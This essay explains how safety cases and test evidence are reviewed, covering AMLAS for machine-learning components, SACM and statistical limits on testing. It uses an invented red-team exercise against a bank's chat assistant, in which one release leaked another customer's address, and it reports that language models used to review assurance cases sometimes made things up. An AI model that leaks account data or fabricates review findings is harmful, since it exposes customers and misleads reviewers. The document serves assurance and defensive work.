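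A reviewer therefore cannot tell whether an unrecorded setting mattered. She needs to see the settings or, better, results under several of them. *Format Sensitivity Index* recommends that evaluators publish their templates and report scores for more than one. It also warns that someone could search for the wording with the most favorable score. If a developer tried twenty wordings and reported only the best result, the number of wordings tried is also local knowledge, and the score means little without it.

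### Knowledge that resists writing

Developers probably cannot solve this problem by writing everything down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone, and the ones that succeeded had dealt personally with people who had already built one. Like the physicists who built these lasers, a red team probably cannot put everything it knows about breaking a language model on paper.

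This objection applies less to reviewing than to copying. Collins's physicists had to build a laser, whereas a reviewer only has to check that one works. The bank's transcripts show what the testers tried, even if the testers cannot explain how they thought of it. But if the testers found nothing, the value of that result depends on how good they were. To measure their skill without anyone having to describe it, the bank could ask the same people to attack an older version of the assistant with known leaks and record how many they find.

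Some knowledge that seems impossible to write down can be written down once someone notices it. Three of the nine participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues, including both software developers, valued how building a safety case disciplined their thinking. A safety specialist with 25 years of experience described what happens when people try to document an argument: "Oh. That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?" Someone at the bank who had to write "a thief behaves like the testers" would probably have reacted the same way.

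A more practical objection is that safety cases are already too long. Haddon-Cave complained of documents whose bulk served to justify an invoice and impress the recipient. Nair and de la Vara warn that in a large system the volume of badly organised evidence can obscure the main argument, and participants in the 2018 interviews rated the difficulty of navigating large safety cases as the most important of the seven challenges. The Nimrod evidence was extensive but hard to consult because, according to the Military Aviation Authority, people could access the full safety case from only one computer, at a BAE Systems site.

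Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, thought a safety case did not need to contain every detail of how a company had assessed each risk, as long as it identified the methods and where to find the details. The bank's safety case should include any fact that would change how the result is interpreted if it were different, such as the model version, the definition of account data or the way the script recognised a balance. The 2,000 transcripts can stay in an archive, provided the safety case gives its location and the reviewer can open it.

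The reviewer needs access to people and to the system to learn whatever remains unwritten. She can watch a tester at work, ask why he stopped when he did, and make a few attempts herself. Haddon-Cave recommended that the people who operate and maintain military equipment have a major role in writing its safety case. He also cited a former railway inspector's complaint that auditors tended to follow paper trails when they should have been checking what happened in practice. Seven of the nine interviewees wanted a wider range of people involved in safety analysis, including external reviewers, and one of the developers particularly wanted people who do not write software.

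Such access takes staff time and may expose commercial secrets. It also gives a persuasive developer a chance to talk a reviewer out of a sound objection. The reviewer should therefore ask the developer to add anything that changes her mind to the safety case. If a tester convinces her that the eleven conversations were harmless, the next reviewer, who may never meet him, must be able to read his explanation and check it against the transcripts.

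## What must a record contain before an outsider can review it?

Before an outsider can review any artifact, whether a test report, a usage log or a proof, its record must contain seven items: the system and its version; the people who produced the artifact; the method; the full result; the acceptance criterion (the condition the result had to meet) and the date it was set; the limits of the finding; and the claim the finding supports. Rules for air traffic software already require or recommend most of these.

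### What goes wrong without each item

The UK Civil Aviation Authority, in *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019), requires evidence about software to come from a known executable version with a known range of configuration data. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, expects companies to give inspectors access to the version-tracking system so they can trace every item of evidence to the software in use. A language model's configuration includes its standing instructions, the tools it can call and the filters on its input and output, and a change to any of these can alter its behaviour.

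Even a small version mismatch can make good evidence worthless. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a test oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct. Engineers validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. The validation gives no information about how the oracle handles the changed requirements, so unless the engineers know more about how the oracle works, the validation is not evidence that it is sound for the new version. A language model that grades another model's answers is also an oracle, so the record should include its version too.

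A record must name the people who did the work so that a reviewer can judge their independence and ask them questions. The names can easily be missing when a developer hires an outside firm. EASA expects a company's arrangements with its contractors to let the regulator assess the contractors during an on-site inspection.

The description of the method should let a reviewer judge whether the test would have revealed a problem if there was one. In its guidance, the CAA asks for an accurate record of the test procedures and environment, and for an assessment of how any differences from real operation affected the results. For the most critical software, the test configuration has to be identical to the operational one. If the bank had disconnected the account database during its tests, the model could not have leaked anything, so 2,000 clean conversations would be worthless as evidence.

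A partial result can mislead just as badly. If the bank's summary reports 1,900 clean conversations and omits 100 that timed out, the reviewer won't know to ask whether the model tended to time out while retrieving a stranger's account. Under the CAA's guidance, the developer should point out any evidence that contradicts a safety requirement, and if the developer cannot resolve the contradiction, the requirement counts as unmet. The developer should also analyse each fault found in testing, because it may be a sign of others.

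The acceptance criterion needs a date so that the reviewer can tell whether the team chose it before seeing the results.

Testers usually know the limits of their own work, but the people who cite it later may not. A team that tested only in English might write that "the model disclosed no account data", and a year later a colleague might quote that sentence to support a Polish-language launch.

Finally, a record must name a claim so that a reviewer has something to test the finding against. Hawkins and Kelly argue in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* that we can determine whether evidence is sufficient only by considering its capability to address a specific, explicit claim. The bank's database log can address sub-claim A, about what the model can read before the identity check, but it can't address sub-claim B by itself because it doesn't show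 what the model told the customer.

How much detail the developer must provide can depend on the stakes. The CAA grades each software requirement from 1 to 5 by the worst credible consequence of failing to meet it, from no immediate effect on safety to an accident, and lowers the grade if other defences would limit the damage. For testing at level 1, a competent organisation need only state, for example, that all tests met their criteria. Level 2 also requires the criteria, the test specification and the results, and level 3 also requires reports on whether the criteria and test data were adequate. Above level 3, independent assessors check the work. On this scale, the statement "red-team testing found no serious problems" might be nearly enough for a feature whose failure would hurt nobody.

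### Direct and backing evidence

Some of the seven items concern the claim itself, and others concern whether to trust the finding. SW01, the software section of the CAA's document, calls the first kind direct evidence and the second backing evidence. Direct evidence comes from an activity or software behaviour that is "directly related to the claim being made". Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is "both credible and soundly based".

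Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, retells a Bertrand Russell story that illustrates the difference. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it. She is right only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The position of the hands is her direct evidence, but she has no backing evidence that the clock is running. The bank's reviewer is in Alice's position if she has a table of results but no information about the test.

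In the CAA's example, a developer claims that its test specifications, scripts and results all apply to a known version of the source code. The direct evidence is that every file has a unique version number, which a version-tracking system controls. The backing evidence includes an audit of the numbers and information about the tracking system's pedigree.

For testing, the CAA expects direct evidence to include the test specifications, the criteria, the results, an analysis of the results, and an analysis of the faults the tests revealed. It also lists fifteen points of backing evidence. For instance, the developer should be able to show that the tests represent the demands of real use, that people independent of the design team carried them out, and that the criteria interpret the safety requirement correctly.

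The guidance also gives three general conditions for acceptable evidence: the developer can show that the evidence came from the processes and products it relates to, any alteration and its justification are visible, and the evidence is available for inspection. Most of SW01 is guidance, so companies may propose other methods if the CAA agrees, but the requirement for a known version is binding.

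Backing evidence may need backing of its own. A careless audit is weak evidence, and checking whether the auditor was careful requires another record. Graydon and Holloway found the same regress, since a writer can always replace evidence with more argument. Rushby would stop adding backing when nobody can imagine new information that would change the verdict. A reviewer can apply that test to each item. For example, she doesn't need to check the auditor of version numbers if she would still accept the result after learning that the audit was sloppy.

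### A record that software can read

A large safety case may refer to hundreds of artifacts, too many to track by hand each time the system changes. The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2022) specifies how to store a safety case so that different programs can exchange it. As a metamodel, it defines which kinds of element a file may contain and how they may be linked. SACM is published by the Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that sets standards for the computer industry.

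In SACM, the bank's test report would be an "artifact", with a version and a date. The place where the bank keeps the file is a "resource". The testing is an "activity" with start and end times, the way of testing is a "technique", and the testers and any organisations and tools involved are "participants". "Events" record when someone created, changed or withdrew the report. "Properties" hold its other characteristics, whether objective, such as a pass or fail, or subjective, such as a judgement of the report's quality. Relationships link all these elements, so the bank could use a program to list every artifact that depends on release 6.2 of the assistant.

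SACM also lets a developer describe an artifact that does not exist yet. A supplier and a certifier can agree at the start on which artifacts the supplier will deliver, and enter each as "abstract" until someone creates it. Nair and de la Vara recommended agreeing on this in advance.

SACM records the link between an artifact and a claim as a separate element and treats it as an assertion by whoever made it. In this case, the bank asserts that the test report is evidence for sub-claim B, and a reviewer may disagree. The author can mark the link as needing support or as an assumption, attach an explanation, or flag the artifact as evidence against the claim. If a reviewer refutes the link, it can stay in the file, marked as defeated.

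SACM makes an artifact's version and date optional, so a file can omit both and still conform. It also has no special element for an acceptance criterion or the limits of a finding, so the bank would have to enter them as properties or notes. These details come from version 2.2. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) page lists version 2.3, from October 2023, and a trial version of 2.4, from September 2026.

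### From a measurement to a useful claim

A complete record may still not explain why the finding supports the claim. Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases, requires the writer to explain this. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) allows only five kinds of step in an argument. Four connect claims to other claims. For example, "decomposition" splits a claim into parts, as the bank did with A and B, and "concretion" makes a general claim more precise, as the bank would by defining "account data". The fifth, "evidence incorporation", connects a claim to an artifact.

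The writer usually needs two steps to get from the artifact to a useful claim. The first, evidence incorporation, uses the artifact to support a claim about "something measured". The second, usually a "substitution", leads from that claim to one about "something useful". In one of the paper's examples, the measured claim is that engineers tested software against its requirements and achieved MC/DC coverage, a demanding standard for how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in the code. The useful claim is that the software contains no unreachable code. An established theory of testing connects the two claims, and the safety case refers to that theory without repeating it.

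The bank's argument for sub-claim B would run like this:

1. The bank starts with an artifact, the archive of 2,000 transcripts.
2. It states a measured claim: in 2,000 attempts, the model disclosed no balance, transaction or address from another customer's account. The justification is that the archive is complete and that the search script recognises these data in every form the model might use.
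3. It states a useful claim: after the identity check, the model discloses data from that customer's account only. The justification has to explain why 2,000 failed attempts make this true.

Each justification may depend on side-claims, further conditions that someone has to support or openly assume. For the measured claim, the bank can check the side-claims by comparing the archive with the server log and by planting balances in sample transcripts to see whether the script finds them. The useful claim is much harder to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby want it to follow necessarily from the measured claim and the side-claims, and if it doesn't, they regard the step as faulty or incomplete. The bank would therefore need a side-claim that the attempts covered every way of reaching another customer's data. Nobody should believe that, and red-teaming has no accepted equivalent of the theory of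 test coverage for aircraft software.

This demand helps the reviewer because it replaces a general unease about testing with a specific doubt, stated in one sentence she can examine. The bank can then narrow the useful claim or support it in another way, for example with a proof about the access-control code. It can also record the doubt and argue that the doubt should not change the decision, which Bloomfield and Rushby allow for doubts the writer has identified and considered.

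They mainly have traditional systems such as aircraft flight control in mind, and they expect near-complete understanding of how a system works. No developer understands a large language model that well. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) nevertheless applies the method to a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks. Separating measured claims from useful claims seems the easiest part to transfer, since the writer can report what the testers counted without understanding how the model works internally.

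### One sentence turned into a record

Suppose the bank hires a red team to test a new release of the chat assistant, and the safety case includes the sentence "red-team testing found no serious problems". The record below could replace that sentence. Its numbers, dates and release names are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | After the identity check, the assistant discloses no balance, transaction or address from any account except the customer's own. |
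| System | Release 6.3 of the assistant. The release file lists the model version, standing instructions, filters and access-control code. Testing began on release 6.2. |
| People | Six testers from an outside firm, none of whom had worked on the assistant. The firm earned a bonus for each confirmed leak. Two bank engineers built the test environment. |
| Method | Testers signed in to a copy of the live system with 5,000 fictional accounts. Each attempt was one conversation of up to 40 messages. In the first round, testers typed 900 attempts by hand and used a program for 300. A script searched every transcript for account data in digits and in words, and two people read 200 transcripts chosen at random. |
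| Acceptance criterion | No disclosure of a balance, transaction or address in any attempt. The risk committee set this on 18 May, and testing began on 1 June. |
| Result for release 6.2 | Fail. Of 1,200 attempts, 1 disclosed another customer's address, 36 timed out and 1,163 disclosed nothing that the criterion covers. |
| Fault and repair | The assistant took the address from the record of a joint account that had since closed. Engineers removed its access to closed accounts and issued release 6.3. |
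| Result for release 6.3 | Pass. Testers repeated the 1,200 attempts and made 300 new ones. None disclosed data that the criterion covers, but 12 timed out. In 7 of the other 1,488, the assistant confirmed that a named person had an account. |
| Limits | English only. No tester continued an attack over several conversations. Engineers had seen the first 1,200 attempts before they made the repair, so only the 300 new ones test it independently. |
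| Backing evidence | The same testers first attacked an old release with 10 known leaks and found 8. An auditor matched the transcripts to the server log. |
| Step from result to claim | Assumes that the copy behaves like the live system, and that the attempts include the methods a thief would use. The bank has evidence for the first assumption only. |
| Location | Transcripts, script, release files and the committee's minutes are in the project archive, which the reviewer can open. |

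The reviewer needs to know about the address leak even though the engineers repaired it, because the repair dealt only with closed accounts and the assistant may be able to read other old records that nobody thought of. Whoever wrote the original sentence may have acted in good faith, since the leak had been repaired by then and no longer seemed serious. The reviewer can also ask why 12 attempts timed out, and whether testers who missed two of ten known leaks might have missed one in the new release. She might reject the claim because it ignores the seven customers whose accounts the assistant confirmed.

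The record does not give a leak rate for real use. The testers chose attempts that seemed likely to work, so the attempts are not a random sample of what customers or thieves will type.

### How a reviewer works through it

In 2007, Kelly proposed a way of reviewing safety arguments that the Goal Structuring Notation standard has since adopted. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes its four stages, and the red-team record shows what each stage might involve.

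The reviewer first works out which claims the writer makes and what supports them, a step called argument comprehension. If the case is badly written, this step becomes what safety engineers call industrial archaeology, and reviewers may spend so much energy on it that they comment only on the presentation. In the red-team record, the reviewer can read the claim in the first row.

She then checks that the argument is well formed. For example, each claim should be a statement that is true or false, and each item of evidence should link to a claim. "No serious problems" fails this check because nobody has defined "serious".

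In the next stage, the expressive sufficiency check, she asks whether the writer has said enough for anyone to judge the argument. According to its entry, the search script recognises data in words as well as digits, but she can't tell from the entry whether it recognises a balance rounded to "about four thousand pounds". She would ask for that detail before criticising the result. Yu and colleagues note that writers sometimes assume the reviewer knows the system as well as its developers do.

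The last stage is argument criticism and defeat, in which she looks for defeaters. Rushby divides possible flaws into evidence too weak for its claim and logic that is wrong or incomplete. Having only 300 fresh attempts is a weakness in the evidence, which the bank can fix with more testing. A thief who spreads an attack over several conversations exposes a gap in the logic that more attempts of the same kind would not close. Hawkins and Kelly's question about capability helps her tell these flaws apart, because she has to consider whether this kind of test could ever have supported the claim.

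Yu and colleagues also tried to automate the review. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and instructed four language models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, to apply them to several safety and other assurance cases. Most of the models reviewed fairly well, but they sometimes made things up or gave advice too general to use, and the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results may understate what software can now do.

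### What a form can and cannot check

A team can fill in all twelve rows of a template without thinking carefully about them. The Nimrod safety case had plenty of paperwork, and a hurried team can write "none known" under "Limits" without considering what the limits are. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, raise a related objection to the standard documents that many AI developers already produce, such as datasheets and model cards. They consider these useful but "nowhere near enough", because the necessary change has to start with the habits of the people who design the system, and documentation tools work from the outside.

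They are probably right that a form cannot make a team reflect, but it can still catch many ordinary mistakes with little effort. A program can confirm that the release in the test log is the one the bank is about to launch, that 18 May comes before 1 June, that the outcomes add up to 1,200 and 1,500, and that nobody has changed the transcripts since the auditor saw them. It could have flagged the mismatch between the March and June versions of the bank's assistant in seconds. The bank can also set stricter rules than SACM does and reject any record without a version number.

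Someone who knows about fraud needs to judge whether forty messages are enough for a determined thief, and whether the bonus was large enough to keep six testers trying after a week without a leak. No program can confirm either from the form, and a completed form may make these questions easier to overlook because no row is blank.

The bank can make box-filling less tempting by accepting "not recorded" as an answer. The reviewer can then follow up on the gap instead of being misled by an invented entry. The bank can also ask for details that are hard to supply without having done the work, such as the most promising attack that failed and why. The reviewer can check the form herself by reading fifty of the 1,500 transcripts, picked at random, to see whether she would have counted them the same way.

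## When is a machine-learning test result acceptable as evidence?

A reviewer with a complete record of a test still has to decide whether the result is good enough for the claim. Engineers have worked out in some detail how to do this for components trained to do one defined task, such as finding pedestrians or road signs in camera images. The developer has to show that the score reflects something that matters for safety, that the test data suit the claim, and that there were enough independent tests to support the claimed failure rate.

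Data matter more in machine learning than in ordinary software. A programmer writes ordinary code to a specification, and a reviewer can compare the two. Nobody can write down what every stop sign looks like from every angle, so developers train a machine-learning component on labelled examples, which take the place of much of the specification. Leaving foggy images out of the data is therefore like leaving fog out of a written specification.

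### From a dangerous event to a test score

AMLAS, the York method for machine-learning components, has six stages. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, uses a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car as its example throughout. Neither version is designed for large language models, whose evaluations raise further problems.

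In the first stage, engineers use the hazards the car faces to set requirements for the detector. If the car misses a stop sign, it may enter a junction at speed, and if it detects one that isn't there, it may brake and be hit from behind. Engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass in that distance and how many camera frames will show each one. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the car's path, report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

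The second stage turns these requirements into something developers can measure during training. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well the boxes it draws fit the signs. The detector must score at least 0.90, including in stated levels of rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

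Because the score combines several qualities, a detector could reach 0.90 while failing one of the three original requirements. Paterson and colleagues therefore expect the developer to justify the threshold, partly by calculating real distances from the images. Experts can review the translated requirements, or engineers can simulate a car whose detector only just meets them and see whether it drives safely. Without such evidence, a reviewer cannot tell from a score of 0.93 whether the car will stop.

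The remaining stages cover the data, the training, the final test and the installation in the car. Each stage has a template in Goal Structuring Notation, and the developer fills the gaps in it with references to artifacts.

| Stage | Main artifacts | Claim they help support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the car, its environment and the detector; safety requirements for the detector | The detector meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
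| 2. Requirements | Measurable safety requirements; results of validating them | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the original ones |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team produced them; validation results | The data are sufficient for training and testing |
| 4. Learning | The trained model; a development log; internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way |
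| 5. Verification | Verification results; justification of the verification data | The model meets each measurable requirement on data its developers have not seen |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions; specification and validation of the car's computer; integration test plan and results | The detector still meets its requirements once installed |

The six completed templates form the safety case for the detector. The test results in the fifth template support only the claim that the model met a requirement on the test data. That template also contains claims that the data were good enough, that the test computer was similar enough to the one in the car, and that the verification was independent of the developers. All of these claims need support before the results count as evidence that the model meets the requirement.

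These neighbouring claims need what the Civil Aviation Authority calls backing evidence. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, sets out an earlier version of the York method that attached a separate "confidence argument" to each artifact for this purpose. The development log is one source of support, since it can show, for example, that the team noticed a model memorising its training images and changed the training to prevent this. It can also show how many candidate models the team compared before choosing one, which matters because the best of fifty candidates may owe part of its internal test score to luck.

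The journal version changed the last stage most. In 2021, that stage had three activities: integrating the model, testing the integration and completing the argument. It now has four, because the team first records its assumptions about the car's hardware and software and then checks whether they hold. In the example, the car's small computer needs a lightweight software library that stores the model's internal numbers less precisely. This may make the detector worse, so the team reruns the verification tests on that computer.

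Paterson and colleagues also want monitoring after deployment, covering the detector's performance and any changes that could make the requirements out of date. They mention an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use revealed a hazard that nobody had identified during design. The tool could detect a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue. A higher test score would not have revealed this problem, and its discovery led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis.

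### What makes a data set good enough

AMLAS has four criteria for data: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

Relevance is how closely the data match the place where the component will work and the equipment it will use. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove images of signs that British roads don't have. The images also come from a different camera than the car's, which the team justifies on the grounds that the two cameras have the same resolution and comparable performance.

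Completeness means that the data cover all the conditions listed in the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes, at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather, with eight levels of obstruction. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might show that the data include no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

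The test data and their labels must be accurate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which a model's errors fell by 30% when researchers had three retinal specialists settle their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote. A reviewer needs to know who labelled the test data and how they handled difficult cases, because a wrong label can make a correct answer look wrong or a wrong answer look correct.

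Balance means having enough examples of each class, or of each feature that matters. An analysis of a Google DeepMind model that predicted acute kidney failure found that 93.6% of the patients in the training data were men, although doctors would use the model for women too. Paterson and colleagues accept that dangerous situations are often rare in real data. They require enough examples of each class for the component to meet its safety requirements, but not necessarily equal numbers.

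A reviewer can check some data requirements more easily than others. In one example from Picardi and colleagues, the training set must include scans from all four models of MRI machine used in British hospitals. The evidence is that it does, which anyone with access to the files can confirm. Another example requires "sufficient" images of pedestrians pushing bicycles, and the evidence is an analysis showing that such images are not under-represented. That analysis would be much easier to review if the developer had stated beforehand how many images would be sufficient.

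No real data set will satisfy every requirement, and Hawkins and colleagues require the developer to justify each discrepancy. They accept that nobody can practicably collect footage of small children running in front of fast cars, but the developer still has to explain why such a gap doesn't undermine the safety argument. Saying that the data were too expensive to collect isn't enough, because that explains only why the gap exists. In the stop-sign example, the team has too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones, so the reviewer has to ask whether the artificial rain affects the detector the same way real rain would.

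### Keeping the verification data apart

AMLAS uses three data sets. Developers train the model on the development data and compare candidates on the internal test data. No one runs a model on the verification data until the developers consider it ready for release.

A model can learn to pass a particular test without learning the skill the test was meant to measure. If developers see that a detector missed a stop sign behind a certain tree, they can train it on that image until it finds the sign, but it may still miss signs behind other trees. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require the team to hide information about the verification data from the developers. Picardi and colleagues have a separate assurance team collect these data and share nothing with the developers until they have a final model.

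AMLAS is iterative, so after a model fails verification, developers may study the failure, collect more data and train a new model. The original verification data is then less independent of development because it has influenced the new model. A reviewer should therefore ask for fresh verification data, for the same reason that only 300 of the bank's 1,500 attempts independently tested its repair.

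The 2021 guidance applied its data requirements to all three sets. Paterson and colleagues instead write that the verification data need not be balanced or complete, and that the people collecting them should look for realistic cases likely to cause problems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The template in the journal version still requires the developer to argue that all three sets meet all four criteria, so a developer who follows the new advice should state which criteria the verification data are not meant to meet.

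Hard cases help find faults, but they distort the measured failure rate. Suppose a detector misses 10% of signs in fog and 0.1% in clear weather, and that 1% of the signs it encounters in use are in fog. Its failure rate in use is then about 0.2%. If half the verification images show fog, the measured rate is about 5%, and if none do, it is 0.1%. To estimate the rate in use, the developer needs a second sample that follows the operational profile (the range and frequency of situations the system will meet). This could be a random selection of the stop signs that test cars passed in a year on the roads where the system will operate.

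### What the car industry's specification adds

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It complements two older standards, ISO 26262 on malfunctions and ISO 21448 on hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a detector failing to recognize a sign in fog.

According to the summary in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the process begins with an assurance argument and safety requirements for the AI system, followed by data management and model development. A company that follows this order starts its argument before it has a model to test, which would avoid the late start that Feakins and colleagues criticise in AI safety cases. The specification recommends drawing the requirements from sources including the safety requirements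 already assigned to the AI system, a definition of its inputs, safety analyses, and shortcomings found in operation.

The specification covers only part of the car. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a component that estimates a battery's charge, begins by working out which parts of the system still fall under ISO 26262 and which need the new specification.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes someone has already turned the tolerable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that this has not happened for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. AMLAS similarly takes the vehicle's safety requirements as given and records this as an assumption. Either method can help a developer argue that a detector finds signs in 95% of frames,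 but the evidence that 95% is enough has to come from the vehicle's safety case.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests drawn from the operational profile and sees no failures. If the component fails with probability *p* on each test, the probability of passing them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, we look for the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

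(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* is about −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, all 3,000 tests would pass less than 5% of the time. A developer who wants to claim 0.01% needs 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, so a team that discards one failure as a "bad test" makes the component look considerably safer.

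The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the developer made its 3,000 tests from 300 recorded street scenes, creating ten variants of each by changing the light, the rain or the colour of the parked cars. If the detector works on one variant of a scene, it will probably work on the others, so each extra variant adds less information than a new scene would.

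Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten variants and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The effective sample is 3,000/5.5, or about 545 tests, and the bound rises to about 0.55%.

| Assumed correlation within a template | Effective number of tests | Approximate 95% upper bound |
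|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.00% |

The developer can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because such a run doesn't show whether failures cluster. It could estimate the correlation from an earlier version that failed more often, or assume a value and state the assumption. The cautious choice is to count only the 300 templates. A reviewer who knows only that the component passed 3,000 tests could be wrong about the bound by a factor of ten.

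A video test of a stop-sign detector can include many frames but few signs. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so a camera recording 30 frames a second over that distance captures about 180 frames of each sign. A test on 18,000 frames therefore covers only about 100 signs. If the detector succeeds in 95% of the frames, it may have missed about nine frames of every sign, which is probably harmless, or it may have missed five signs completely. The pooled score is the same in both cases, so the developer should also report results for each sign.

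### Doubts that more tests do not remove

A statistical bound covers only the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) places this uncertainty within a four-level hierarchy adapted from the economist Sheila Dow. The two lowest levels cover chance variation and statistical confidence, which a developer can quantify. The third is about whether the evidence is complete and valid, for instance whether the sample resembles real use. At the fourth level, people may not understand the situation well enough to know what a representative sample would contain.

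The paper defines an acceptably safe component by its failure rate over all permitted inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs. Test results usually weight every sampled input equally. The paper calls the unknown difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the "assurance gap". More tests of the same kind will narrow the statistical bound, but they won't close the gap if the test set leaves out inputs such as temporary signs at roadworks.

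The paper applies this analysis to software that recognises pedestrians. The top-level doubt is that nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like. One remedy is to change the requirement so that the car must detect every obstacle, human or not. The developer could also restrict where the car drives or collect more observations from use. The first two remedies make the claim easier to support without improving the test.

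The same approach helps a reviewer question a proposed safeguard. Suppose the developer adds software that warns the car when an image is unlike anything in the training data. The paper separates doubts about the context, the evidence and the inference. The developer has to show that strange images occur and cause failures, that the software catches them, and that catching them will noticeably reduce the overall failure rate. The evidence is hard to get because such images are rare and nobody has precisely defined which images count as strange. A test on a thousand artificially strange images would mainly address whether the software works, and would leave the other two doubts largely unresolved.

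### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion

The stop-sign detector has a fairly modest target for each frame, but some safety requirements are far stricter. A common one for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this figure is not unreasonable. It leaves a probability of about 0.1 that a given system will fail catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

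Under the 3/*n* rule, a claim of at most one failure per billion hours would require three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

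Faster testing helps only in special cases. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 16 days. A flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so there are no long gaps between inputs to skip.

Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

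Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine what an observer believed before a test with what the test showed. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge and a program runs for *t* hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. An observer who concludes after a 1,000-hour test that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours must essentially have believed this before the test.

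Redundancy does not reduce the testing needed to show that a system rarely fails, because separately written programs may fail together. Suppose three teams write separate programs for the same task, each wrong once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the programs fail independently, at least two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the rate could be as high as about one failure in 100 hours. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing the same reliability for a single program.

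Experiments give good reason to doubt independence. In a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably hard for the next version too.

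Someone could make the same mistake with the stop-sign detector. Suppose the car stops if the detector finds the sign in any of ten frames, and the detector misses the sign in 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, the car would miss about one sign in ten trillion (0.05¹⁰). But a branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next nine, so the true rate could be closer to one in twenty. An argument that multiplies moderate failure rates to get an extremely low one needs evidence that the failures are independent.

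In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic conclusion still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test software worked properly and could recognise a wrong answer. They also rejected a view others had attributed to them, that testing has the same numerical limit for every system. What a developer can show by testing depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required.

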